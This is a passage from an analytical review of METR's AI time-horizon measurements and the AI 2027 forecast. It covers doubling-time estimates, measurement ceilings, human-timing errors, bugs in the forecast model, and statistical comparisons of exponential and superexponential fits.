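The November estimate also has a wide interval, from 64 to 149 days per doubling (2.1 to 4.9 months), which corresponds to growth of about 52-fold to 5.5-fold a year. The interval contains the earlier estimate of 131 days, so METR's two trends are compatible with no change of pace since 2023, but also with a considerable speed-up. On TH1.1 alone, growth since 2024 had already looked like about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, which matches the November estimate. A faster exponential with a constant doubling time would give the same figure again from later data, while shrinking doubling times would tend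 to give a lower one. With an interval this wide, though, the match could be a coincidence.

News coverage of the update leaves out the periods that the doubling times cover. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the original chart as showing a doubling every four months. METR's headline figure in March 2025 was seven months, and four months fits only the more recent models. The new figure of 3.6 months looks like hardly any change from four months but a doubling of the pace from seven, and neither comparison uses matching periods.

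### Few long tasks

METR has the fewest tasks at the lengths needed to measure the newest models, which have the longest time horizons. TH1.0 had 14 tasks of eight hours or more out of 170, and TH1.1 has 31 out of 228. The added long tasks helped narrow the interval for Claude Opus 4.5. Its upper end was 4.4 times the model's time horizon on TH1.0 and 2.3 times on TH1.1. But according to Metavert, only five tasks take people 16 hours or more.

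The success curve makes the shortage worse. Solved for the time horizon, METR's formula becomes

h = t · (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

where p is the agent's success rate on tasks of length t. Take β = 1 and tasks of one hour. An agent that succeeds on 50% of them has a one-hour time horizon. If the true rate is 55%, the time horizon is 1.2 hours, so an error of five percentage points matters little. An agent that succeeds on 90% has a nine-hour time horizon. If its true rate is 95%, the time horizon is 19 hours, and if it is 85%, the time horizon is 5.7 hours.

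A success rate near 90% has a smaller sampling error than one near 50%, but this only partly offsets the effect. With equal numbers of tasks, the error in the logarithm of the time horizon is still about 1.7 times as large near 90% as near 50%. The example also shows why the intervals stretch further upwards than downwards. Raising the success rate by five percentage points more than doubles the nine-hour horizon, while lowering it by five points cuts the horizon by 37%.

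More long tasks would fix this, because METR could see directly where a strong agent starts to fail. Without them, METR has to extrapolate from the few failures on shorter tasks.

Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest case of a wide error bar. Cotra reports a time horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. The interval spans 3.6 doublings, which is 13 months of progress at 3.6 months per doubling.

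The growth rate between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours and came out two and a half months before Opus 4.6. The point estimate for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, which implies a doubling time of two months. The interval around that estimate runs from barely any improvement over Opus 4.5 to a doubling every 20 days.

The raw results still leave little doubt that Opus 4.6 could do long tasks. By Cotra's count, the task set had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. In January 2026, Cotra had forecast that the best time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, but within weeks judged that much too low. The uncertainty is about how far past eight hours the model's ability extends, which determines whether the data show superexponential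 growth.

### The regularization error

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the regularization it used when fitting the success curves. Regularization is a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. According to METR, the correction lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. Aigazine had reported METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 as about 14.5 hours, with an interval from six hours to nearly 98. The corrected estimate was 12 hours, and the top of the interval fell to 66.

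The formula for h implies that the same error in the slope can affect new models more than old ones. A penalty on the slope makes the success curve flatter, so β comes out too small. Suppose β should be 1 and the fit gives 0.93. An agent that succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks has a true time horizon of 1.5 hours, and the flatter curve overstates it by 3%. For an agent that succeeds on 92%, the true horizon is 11.5 hours and the flatter curve gives 13.8, which is 20% too long. The error grows as the time horizon gets further beyond the tasks that determine the curve.

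This kind of error can make exponential growth look superexponential, because it raises the newest time horizons more than the earliest ones. If the newest time horizons were 25% too high, which a 20% reduction would correct, the error would add about a third of a doubling. That would shorten the average doubling time by only 4% over three years with 8.4 doublings, but by about 10% over one year with three doublings. When r = 0.9, each doubling also takes 10% less time than the one before.

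METR found and fixed this mistake, but it concludes more generally that results depend more on choices of analysis as agents approach the limit of the task set. In METR's test, removing Opus 4.6's failures on easy tasks had an effect of similar size. METR has said that a more flexible curve would fit better than the two-parameter one, but it kept the simpler curve partly to make the method easy to understand.

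### The 16-hour ceiling

METR released TH1.1 at the end of January 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already described it as nearly saturated, meaning the best agents could do most of the tasks. In April, Lee (2026) suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete. On May 8, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its page, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this task set.

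The estimate for Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval is proportionally narrower than the one for Opus 4.6, but this doesn't make the measurement better, because resampling the data only measures how much the result depends on which of the existing tasks METR used. The set has no 50-hour tasks, so the interval doesn't account for how the agent would do on them.

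A ceiling tends to hide acceleration. If the true time horizon of Mythos Preview was 30 hours and an analyst plots it at 16, the chart understates its newest point by almost a whole doubling. Growth then seems to level off when it may have been speeding up. Leaving such models out removes the most recent evidence, where steady and shrinking doubling times differ most. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* notes that four growth curves fit the TH1.1 results about equally well.

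### Longer tasks in TH2

In TH2, Kinniment and colleagues raised the maximum task length to about 200 hours, or five work weeks. METR can now observe where agents fail on tasks of 16 to 200 hours, a range that includes a one-week time horizon and in which TH1.1 had almost no tasks.

There is little room above 40 hours, since 200 hours is 2.3 doublings away, or about eight months at 3.6 months per doubling. Estimates would become unreliable before then, as they did on TH1.1, because an agent needs to fail on a fair number of tasks for the curve to have a clear midpoint. The title of METR's post describes capabilities as both improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

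Human times are also less certain for the longer tasks. Even in TH1.1, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. It used estimates for the other 26 (84%), compared with about 20% of the shorter tasks. Faisal reports that most human times in the new set are estimates. Timing several skilled people on a five-week task would be expensive, and some of them would give up.

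With TH2, agents no longer run out of tasks at 16 hours, but the task lengths are less well known. Joining TH2 to TH1.1 could also distort the trend. If the human times in TH2 were on average 50% too long compared with those in TH1.1, the line would jump by 0.58 of a doubling at the switch to TH2. If the switch fell in a year with three true doublings, the doubling time for that year would appear to be 3.3 months instead of four.

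This may be part of why more and longer tasks have not produced a more precise trend. The upper bound of the November interval is 2.3 times its lower bound, compared with 1.5 times for the January estimate. A narrower interval for each model doesn't guarantee a more precise estimate of the growth rate, especially if the new measurements cover a short period.

A rough calculation shows how precise the readings would have to be to distinguish steady exponential growth from superexponential growth. Suppose the best time horizon went from five hours to 40 in the 12 months after Opus 4.5 came out. If growth was steady, each of the three doublings took four months. If each doubling instead took 0.9 times as long as the one before, the first took 4.4 months and the third 3.6.

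| Time after Claude Opus 4.5 | Steady growth | Shrinking doubling times, r = 0.9 | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 7.7 hours | 7.3 hours | about 12 hours (5.3 to 66), Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 4.5 months | 10.9 hours | 10.1 hours | at least 16 hours (8.5 to 55), Claude Mythos Preview |

The two curves never differ by more than 10% during the year, and each passes through both intervals. The central estimates lie above both curves, which if anything suggests fast growth early in the year and slower growth later. But that pattern could easily be due to measurement error, and the comparison mixes TH1.1 readings in the middle of the year with a TH2 reading at the end.

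Cotra's forecasts show the risk of relying on a single new measurement. In January, Cotra put the 80th percentile for the end of 2026 at around 40 hours. In March, after the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra raised the end-of-year guess to more than 100 hours on METR's kind of software task. November's work-week figure is close to the January 80th percentile and well below the March guess, although the year was not over and the task set had changed.

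The update also includes work that can't be measured in hours. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its researchers judged none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Faisal writes that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. Grades like these can show that models are improving, but they don't give a doubling time, and METR has too few tasks of this kind to say much about how fast the improvement is.

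### Uncertain human times

METR's calculation gives each task a single human completion time and treats it as exact. But METR may have timed only two or three people on a task, and sometimes none of them finished it. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data, including this uncertainty throughout the calculation.

Accounting for noise in the human times changed the doubling times by less than 10%. The doubling time fell by about a third, from 196 days to 131, so this noise can't explain the faster pace since 2023. The intervals on individual time horizons widened by 14%.

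The time horizons themselves were less certain. METR leaves out failed human attempts at a task, though someone who gives up after six hours would presumably have needed more than six. Taking failed attempts into account made the time horizons 28–47% longer. The possible systematic error is a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or 1.2 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, an error that large could move the date when agents reached a given time horizon by about five months without changing how fast they were improving.

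This is reassuring about the average pace of growth, but less so about curvature. A doubling time fitted to several years depends on all the models in those years, so an error in the newest few changes it little. If the latest time horizons were overestimated by half a doubling, a true three-year doubling time of 131 days would be measured as about 124, well within ErnestScribbler's 10%. The same error would shorten the measured doubling time for the last year alone from four months to 3.4, which could make steady growth appear to accelerate.

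### Errors that shift the line and errors that bend it

Whether an error in human times bends the line depends on how it varies with the length of the task. Suppose METR's recorded time for a task is related to the true time t by

recorded time = c · t^a

If a = 1, every recorded time is wrong by the same factor c, which only moves the whole line up or down. METR thinks its human times are probably too long because the people it hires are new to each project, but this doesn't affect the doubling time if it adds the same percentage to every task's time.

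If *a* is some other number, the error grows or shrinks steadily with length. Each true doubling then appears on the chart as *a* doublings, so a straight line stays straight, but a true doubling time of *d* months appears as *d*/*a* months. With *a* = 1.25, a true doubling time of five months looks like four.

A false bend appears only if *a* changes along the scale. If recorded times are right up to eight hours and *a* is 1.25 beyond that, a steady four-month doubling time falls to 3.2 months when agents pass eight hours, even though real progress has not sped up. Agents passed eight hours in early 2026, and METR switches from timings to estimates at about the same task length. The scale is also uneven at shorter lengths. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from two to 30 minutes.

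The estimates for long tasks could also be too low. People often underestimate how long big projects take, and if METR's experts do the same, the chart understates recent growth.

ErnestScribbler identifies a possible bias that can't be tested with the public data. METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people. They would finish faster than the people who did the easier tasks, so the recorded times for the harder tasks would be too short by comparison. Time horizons would then be increasingly understated as agents moved on to harder tasks, and real growth would be faster than the chart shows. This could hide acceleration if the skill gap widened as tasks got longer. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

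Cotra points out that longer tasks tend to be easier to divide, a problem that accurate timing wouldn't solve. A one-hour debugging task is almost impossible to split between people, but a month-long project is much easier, and most projects that take one person a year might be bundles of tasks that take a few weeks. METR tries to use only tasks that can't be split trivially, but this gets harder as the tasks get longer. If a 200-hour task is closer to a bundle of shorter ones, it is easier for an AI agent than its length suggests, and time horizons will rise sharply once agents can handle the pieces and keep track of them.

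Cotra doubts this would work completely, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for people who never see the whole might itself take two months. Her METR colleague Tom Cunningham has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, which would put long tasks closer together. If an eight-hour task can't be divided but a team could finish a 200-hour task in 60 hours, the gap between them shrinks from 4.6 doublings to 2.9. Time horizons that seem to accelerate between 8 and 200 hours of one person's work could therefore be growing steadily when measured in team time.

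## The AI 2027 curve against later measurements

AI 2027, published in April 2025, contains the best-known forecast of superexponential growth in time horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet led METR's chart at the time, so measurements of every later model test the forecast against data that nobody could have used to make it. The forecast exists in two versions, a simulation and a line on a graph, which implied quite different time horizons for the end of 2025. Both versions contained programming errors.

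### The simulation

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) tried to predict when an AI company would first have a "superhuman coder". They defined this as an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast, and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every human research engineer. The simpler of their two methods extends METR's trend until the time horizon is long enough for that job.

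The AI 2027 curve starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. The first doubling takes 4.5 months in the median case, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to nine months. The 4.5-month figure is a compromise between METR's seven months for 2019 to 2025, about 3.5 months for 2024 onwards, and 2.5 months on a separate coding benchmark. The two forecasters disagreed widely about the 80% time horizon the curve has to reach. Lifland's median was ten working years, with a range from one month to 1,200 years, and Jurkovic's was six weeks.

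Each simulation run then randomly selects one of three growth patterns. Lifland assigned probabilities of 45% to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to growth that slows down, while Jurkovic chose 50%, 40% and 10%. In a superexponential run, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, which is the r = 0.9 curve. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, that curve reaches infinity after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, at the start of 2029.

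The simulation applies a separate research speed-up to all three shapes. As AI systems take over research work, a multiplier on algorithmic progress rises from about 1.1 to 8.5 (Lifland) or 5.5 (Jurkovic) by the time the superhuman coder arrives. Algorithms account for half of all progress, and the other half, from computing power, continues at its normal pace. Even the runs labelled exponential therefore grow faster than exponentially in calendar time.

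The code for this speed-up had a bug. Lifland meant to interpolate the gain over normal speed, from 0.1 to 7.5, so that a run halfway to the superhuman coder would have a multiplier of 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87. The code instead interpolated the whole multiplier, from 1.1 to 8.5, which gives √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06. Simulated research therefore sped up much too early, and according to the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the median arrival date was about nine months too soon.

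With the bug, Lifland's median for this method was August 2027. The second method, which Lifland trusted more, gave December 2028, and Lifland's overall judgement was 2030. In the AI 2027 story the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, earlier than any of these.

### The published graph

The line on the AI 2027 website was a simplified curve, not an output of the simulation. Lifland intended it to reach the superhuman coder's horizon at about the right date for the story. Each doubling was supposed to take 15% less time than the last, rather than 10%, as a crude substitute for modeling the research speed-up.

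In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), a computational physicist who writes as titotal recounts noticing that the line matched neither the stated parameters nor the code. Lifland then plotted it against actual runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027 and agreed that it did not represent them. Months later, the AI Futures Project found that the line didn't match its own description either. The program had applied the 15% reduction to doublings of the logarithm of the time horizon. If the horizon is counted in minutes, one such doubling goes from 16 minutes to 256, and the next from 256 to about 65,000, so only a few fit on the chart. The published line climbed faster in 2025 than the intended one would have, but reached a similar horizon at the start of 2027.

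### The test at 80% success

The published AI 2027 curve reached about four hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5, released that August, had an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes, with a 95% interval from 8 to 65 minutes. To match the curve, agents would have needed 3.3 doublings by the end of the year, or one about every six weeks.

The published AI 2027 curve put the 80% time horizon at four hours at the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a 50% time horizon of five hours. Because 50% horizons are usually four to six times as long as 80% horizons, this corresponds to 50 to 75 minutes at 80% success, so the curve was 1.7 to 2.3 doublings too high. By the same ratio, an agent needs a 50% horizon of 16 to 24 hours for its 80% horizon to reach four hours. Claude Mythos Preview may have had one that long in April 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, at about 40 hours, very probably did by November.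 Agents therefore reached the curve's end-of-2025 value about four to eleven months late.

This conversion probably overstates the agents' 80% time horizons. Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon would convert to an 80% horizon of two to three hours, but its success curve was unusually shallow, so the true figure is probably lower.

The simulation matched the 2025 measurements much better than the graph did. The table's curves use Lifland's median parameters and start at 15 minutes on 1 April 2025. The row for the intended graph line is a reconstruction that assumes the line was meant to reach ten working years in March 2027.

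| 80% time horizon | End of 2025 | Mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published graph line | about 4 hours | – |
| Intended graph line, r = 0.85 | 1.7 hours | 190 hours |
| Simulation, r = 0.9, research speed-up as coded | 1.6 hours | 1,700 hours |
| Simulation, r = 0.9, research speed-up as intended | 1.3 hours | 32 hours |
| r = 0.9, no research speed-up | 1.1 hours | 10.5 hours |
| Constant 4.5-month doubling, no research speed-up | 1 hour | 5 hours |
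| Measured, converted from 50% time horizons | 0.8 to 1.3 hours | 7 to 10 hours |

At the end of 2025, the curves below the published line differed from one another by less than a factor of two, which is within METR's error bars for a single model. By November 2026, they differed by a factor of more than 300. The measurements were then seven or eight doublings below the original simulation and about two doublings below the version with the speed-up corrected.

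The last two curves are harder to separate. The curve with shrinking doubling times gives ten and a half hours and the curve with a constant doubling time gives five, a difference of only about one doubling, and the converted measurement lies between them. If GPT-6 Astra's success curve is as shallow as that of Opus 4.6, its true 80% time horizon is shorter than seven hours and closer to the constant-doubling curve. The test is therefore strong evidence against the large research speed-up that the simulation assumed for 2026, but it provides little evidence on whether doublings become easier as horizons lengthen.

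### The argument over GPT-5

Critics called GPT-5's 25-minute time horizon strong evidence against AI 2027's superexponential model. They had good reason to judge the forecast by its graph, because the caption described the graph as a simplified version of the timelines model. Lifland accepted this and agreed that progress seemed slower than in AI 2027, but replied that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the simulated superexponential paths that lead to a superhuman coder in March 2027, with or without the bug in the research speed-up. Fixing the bug made the fit to GPT-5 slightly worse.

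The arithmetic supports Lifland on this point. GPT-5 came out 4.2 months after the simulation's starting date. By then, both the r = 0.9 curve without any research speed-up and a constant 4.5-month doubling had reached 29 minutes. A measurement of 25 minutes contradicted the graph but fits both of these curves, so it was not evidence for or against superexponential growth.

The result also depends on the starting date. The AI Futures Project, which gives GPT-5's 80% horizon as 26 minutes, calculates a doubling time of about seven months when measuring from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release in February, and about four months when measuring from the forecast's publication on 1 April. The second figure seems to contain an error, because it is based on 3.2 months between 1 April and 7 August. The correct interval is 4.2 months, which gives a doubling time of 5.3 months. From either starting date, the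 time horizon had not yet doubled once, which is too little growth to show whether doubling times are getting shorter.

Supporters of the forecast had made a similar mistake in the other direction. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 was close to the published line, and Kokotajlo wrote that the new data seemed consistent with the superexponential prediction, but added that it was far too early to tell. The project later conceded that o3 was minor evidence, and mostly about how fast time horizons were doubling rather than whether the doubling time was shrinking. It also argued that using the wrong line had understated its case, since the simulation's central path was lower in 2025 and the new models would have appeared further above that path.

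In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project's review of its own forecasts, found that 80% time horizons were advancing at 1.04 times the pace of a central simulated path to the scenario's 2027 date, though more slowly than the "erroneously graphed" line. The central path is the single run closest to the middle of those that arrive on the scenario's date, so it may not match the median-parameter curves in the table.

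Staying close to such a path in 2025 was fairly easy, because a superexponential path that ends in March 2027 can start slowly, with most of its growth in the last months. The months since then have been a much harder test. AI 2027 explained its graph as showing that by March 2027 agents would complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a skilled person years. Going from ten hours in November 2026 to even one working year of 2,000 hours would take 7.6 doublings in about four months, or one every 16 days. Companies may have better unreleased models, but Lifland and Jurkovic's median estimate of that lead was only 1.2 months. The 2027 paths that were still plausible after GPT-5 now look very unlikely.

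### titotal's critique of the model

In June 2025, before GPT-5's release, titotal criticised the simulation's structure, including the curve itself. In the superexponential runs, the starting horizon does not affect when the horizon becomes infinite, so an agent that starts at one nanosecond reaches infinity on the same day as one that starts at 15 minutes. When a Reddit user ran the full simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the most common arrival date for the superhuman coder was still in 2026.

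The AI Futures Project replied that the starting horizon should not be changed on its own. If doublings get easier as agents become more capable, then agents with a much shorter horizon are further back on the same curve, where doublings take longer. Mathematically, this answers the objection. Fifteen nanoseconds is about 36 doublings below 15 minutes, and if each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the first would take about 16 years.

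The reply does make the forecast depend almost entirely on two numbers that are hard to measure: the first doubling time and the reduction per doubling. With a 10% reduction, the horizon becomes infinite 25 to 90 months after the start, depending on where the first doubling time falls in the forecasters' range. A 5% reduction would double both figures. The April version treated the 10% as certain, although titotal found it to be one of the model's most influential parameters. Lifland added uncertainty about it in May.

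titotal also showed how little the data restricted the choice of curve. Two superexponential curves with three adjustable numbers each fitted METR's 11 data points almost equally well. One becomes infinite by 2030, while the other reaches a few months. The AI Futures Project agreed with this part of the critique and said it would have fitted well on its own blog.

The research speed-up did worst when titotal ran it backwards. A sensible model should roughly reproduce the past, but this one put the speed multiplier for algorithmic research in 2022 at about 0.6. The multiplier compares research with AI to research without it, so a value below 1 would mean that AI tools had been slowing researchers down. The interpolation bug caused this error. With the bug fixed, the multiplier stays above 1 in the past, and the superexponential curve fits old time horizons much better. The project attributed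 that good fit largely to luck, because nobody had checked it before publication. The exponential curve fitted the earliest models worse after the correction, as expected from a curve with a doubling time well below the historical seven months.

The second forecasting method was supposed to begin by extrapolating scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR, to estimate when agents would match the best humans. But titotal found that the code never used the fitted curve, and that the forecasters had entered their own dates for that milestone. Lifland said the curve had informed those dates. The project defended using judgement, but essentially accepted that the RE-Bench step served no purpose and dropped it from the next model.

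One of the original arguments for superexponential growth also failed, as the forecasters now acknowledge. Lifland and Jurkovic had suggested that companies now release models sooner after training them, and that correcting for this would make the trend look more superexponential. But if older models were finished long before their release, the real gap between old and new models is longer than the chart shows, so recent growth was slower than it appears.

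The two sides disagree most about what to do when data can't settle the shape of a curve. titotal wants a model to have strong theoretical support or a record of matching observations before anyone relies on it, and thinks this one has neither. The AI Futures Project answers that people have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines, and that intuition combined with a flawed model is better than intuition alone. It said it should have given superexponential growth a higher probability than the original 45%, because of the arguments from general intelligence and from long-task skills. It regards the measured curvature as weak evidence in either direction.

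Lifland expects substantial acceleration to begin somewhere between weeks and months of task length, which makes the hypothesis difficult to test with METR's data. Lifland's guesses about the relative difficulty of doublings, made without looking at what they implied, gave r = 0.93 between hour-long and week-long tasks and r = 0.7 between week-long and year-long tasks. An 80% time horizon of several weeks would usually go with a 50% time horizon of several months, but the longest tasks in TH2 take about five weeks. On this view, doublings should have sped up only slightly so far, and most of the acceleration would come after METR had run out of tasks long enough to measure it.

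### What moved the forecasts

The first large revision came within a month and was not prompted by new models. In May 2025 Lifland moved the time-horizon method's median from August 2027 to February 2029. Taking better account of diminishing returns to research added 13 months. Replacing the fixed 45% chance of superexponential growth with one that starts at about 25% and rises as time horizons lengthen added another five. With all the corrections that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had prompted, the median became November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

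In December, the AI Futures Project replaced the simulation with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which still measures progress by METR's time horizons but ties them to effective compute instead of the calendar. Each doubling of the time horizon requires a fixed fraction of the effective compute that the previous doubling required, with a median of 0.92.

With median parameters, the old superexponential simulation reached the superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new model in December 2031. The project breaks down those five years as follows:

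| Source of the change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Weaker research speed-up before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments as a limit on research | 1 year |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |

Slower-than-expected growth in 80% time horizons accounted for only 0.6 years of the last item. Measurements therefore caused about an eighth of the delay, and corrections to the modelling caused most of the rest. The calculation excluded Claude Opus 4.5's strong result at 50% success because the model uses only 80% time horizons.

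The forecast still depended heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. With Kokotajlo's other parameters unchanged, a purely exponential trend delayed the predicted full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. An exponential trend with the recent four-month doubling time moved the prediction up to 2030. Kokotajlo preferred the superexponential curve on theoretical grounds, but was inclined not to treat the speed-up since 2024 as evidence for it, because progress on other benchmarks had also sped up and a temporary expansion of reinforcement learning could explain both.

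New measurements had a larger effect in early 2026, this time moving the forecasts earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. This milestone is somewhat weaker than the superhuman coder. A company reaches it when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Because of TH1.1 and the results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the current doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5.

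Lifland had returned to the April 2025 figure. The update describes the new models as continuing the fast trend that began in 2024, which supports a faster exponential at least as much as it supports shrinking doubling times. Part of Kokotajlo's change was unrelated to the slope. Impressed by Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo reduced the 80% time horizon needed for an automated coder from three years to one, which takes 1.6 fewer doublings to reach.

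Later in 2026 the project reduced its reliance on time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adds two other ways to forecast when the automated coder will arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their programmers. It gives the most weight to the programmer speedup method. It explains that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough, and that disagreement over superexponential growth leads to very different dates. The three methods gave similar answers, and the forecasts moved only slightly earlier.

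The same update estimates that events are moving at 70–90% of the speed in AI 2027, up from the roughly 65% the project assumed in its previous update. This estimate combines many kinds of prediction, so the scenario as a whole can be nearly on schedule even though its time-horizon curve is not.

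## Statistical comparisons of exponential and superexponential fits

AI 2027 used one of many possible superexponential curves, and a gentler one might still fit the measurements better than an exponential does. Several analysts have tested this by fitting competing curves to METR's time horizons. They reached different conclusions, largely because they used different models, starting years and ways of scoring a fit.

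### A straight line through six years

Kwa and colleagues made the first comparison, fitting linear, exponential and hyperbolic curves to the time horizons of 12 frontier models released between 2019 and early 2025. The exponential curve accounted for at least 96% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.96) in every variant of the analysis, and the other two fitted poorly. METR still cites this result to explain why it draws a straight line on its logarithmic chart.

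A rough check with three models shows what the result can rule out. By the paper's estimates, the time horizon was about two seconds for GPT-2 (February 2019) and about 110 minutes for o3 (April 2025). The table lists the time horizon at GPT-4's release in March 2023 on different curves through those two points.

| Curve from GPT-2 to o3 | Time horizon in March 2023 |
|---|---|
| Linear growth | 73 minutes |
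| Steady exponential | 7 minutes |
| Superexponential, r = 0.9 | 2 minutes |
| Superexponential, r = 0.5 | 6 seconds |
| GPT-4, measured | about 4 minutes |

The measured value comes from Nguyen and Fithian, who do not dispute METR's exponential trend. Linear growth gives a value far too high for 2023, and the r = 0.5 curve gives one far too low. The r = 0.5 curve is the simplest hyperbola, h = a/(T − t), in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before. It is presumably the hyperbola that Kwa and colleagues rejected, since they avoided curves with more than two adjustable parameters. The steady exponential and the r = 0.9 curve both miss GPT-4's measured value by a little under a factor of two, in opposite directions.

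The high R² doesn't distinguish between those two curves either. If time horizons had followed the r = 0.9 curve exactly from GPT-2 to o3, with evenly spaced releases and no measurement error, a straight line on the logarithmic chart would still have had an R² of about 0.98. The 2025 comparison is therefore good evidence against both linear growth and a very steep hyperbola, but it provides almost no evidence for or against the kind of curve that AI 2027 assumed.

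Kwa and colleagues considered richer curves and decided against them. One was a double exponential, in which the logarithm of the time horizon itself grows exponentially:

log h(t) = a + b · exp(c · t)

When c is small, this is nearly a straight line, so the double exponential can always fit the same data at least as well as the ordinary exponential, and will usually fit slightly better. With only 12 models, they expected the extra flexibility to fit noise.

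There were hints of a faster recent trend. The time horizon of o3 was above the long-run line by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). On the longer tasks alone, models from 2023 to 2025 gave a doubling time of 172 days, compared with 207 days for the whole period, though the difference was within the margin of error. The paper recommended a change-point test, which estimates whether and when a slope changed, but METR had measured only seven frontier models from 2024 and early 2025. When METR combined its January 2026 estimates with the old ones for models from before 2023, the trend was slightly less straight than before, though its overall doubling time hadn't changed.

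### Predicting models that the curves had not seen

A fairer way to compare simple and flexible curves is to hide some of the data. A flexible curve that has fitted noise will predict new models badly, however well it describes the old ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, applied this idea to four measures of ability:

- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon on TH1.1
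- the Epoch Capabilities Index
- an index of several mathematics benchmarks
- an index from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code

Epoch built the last two with item response theory, a family of statistical models that jointly estimate test-takers' ability and the difficulty of questions.

The analysis compared eight candidate curves on each measure. The slowest-growing was a single straight line. Two others allowed the slope to change. One was a line that could bend once if the data justified it, and the other used separate lines for reasoning models and all other models. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024, work through a problem in a long chain of text before they answer. The remaining five curves accelerated smoothly: a line with a logarithmic correction, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola.

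For time horizons, Epoch first fitted each curve to the models released up to January 2024 and measured how far the curve's predictions were from the time horizons of later models. It then added models to the fitting data one at a time, repeating the test after each addition until the end of the record. The main score was the typical error over the following six months, a period Epoch chose in advance. Epoch also checked whether dropping single observations or blocks of them changed which curve ranked first.

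Separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit best on time horizons, the Epoch Capabilities Index and mathematics. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, a single straight line fit best.

In terms of time horizons, the best-performing description is a faster exponential with a jump at the change, but its margin was small. Several of the smooth curves also performed well on each of the three accelerating measures, and Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate. The pair of lines also benefited from hindsight, because Epoch knew by 2026 to separate out reasoning models, which a forecaster in early 2024 would not have known.

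None of the eight curves exactly matches the one in AI 2027. In Epoch's hyperbola, the logarithm of the time horizon rises like 1/(T − t). In AI 2027, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the last, so the logarithm rises like −log(1 − t/T), which is much less steep near T. Over a few years, the quadratic and the power law are closer to that shape. Both are among the smooth curves that the pair of lines outperforms only slightly, if at all, after allowing for noise.

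Epoch also found a speed-up in general ability and in mathematics, at about the time when AI companies increased reinforcement learning and let models compute for longer. This favours faster AI progress over easier doublings at long task lengths as the explanation. But the speed-up may not extend to all kinds of work, because programs can check answers in programming and mathematics, which makes both well suited to reinforcement learning. WeirdML gives models five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have had less reason to train models for those conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a speed-up there.

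If companies release models more often, a chart of record-holders gains points faster and can look steeper. To guard against this, Epoch repeated the analysis with the main numbered releases of three companies and with daily values in place of individual models, and the broad conclusions held up.

### Four trajectories with nearly the same score

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, compared linear, quadratic, power-law and S-curve trends in the ability of AI models. A linear trend in ability corresponds to steady exponential growth in time horizons, and the S-curve has a ceiling. METR fits its trend to time horizons it has already estimated, whereas Moss estimated task difficulty, model ability and the trend in ability together, using individual results on TH1.1 up to GPT-5.2.

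Moss scored the four trends by estimating how much probability each would give to results left out of the fit. The total scores differed by at most about six points, and a second measure of accuracy was nearly identical for all four. Their forecasts differed much more. Under the linear trend, the doubling time was 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1.

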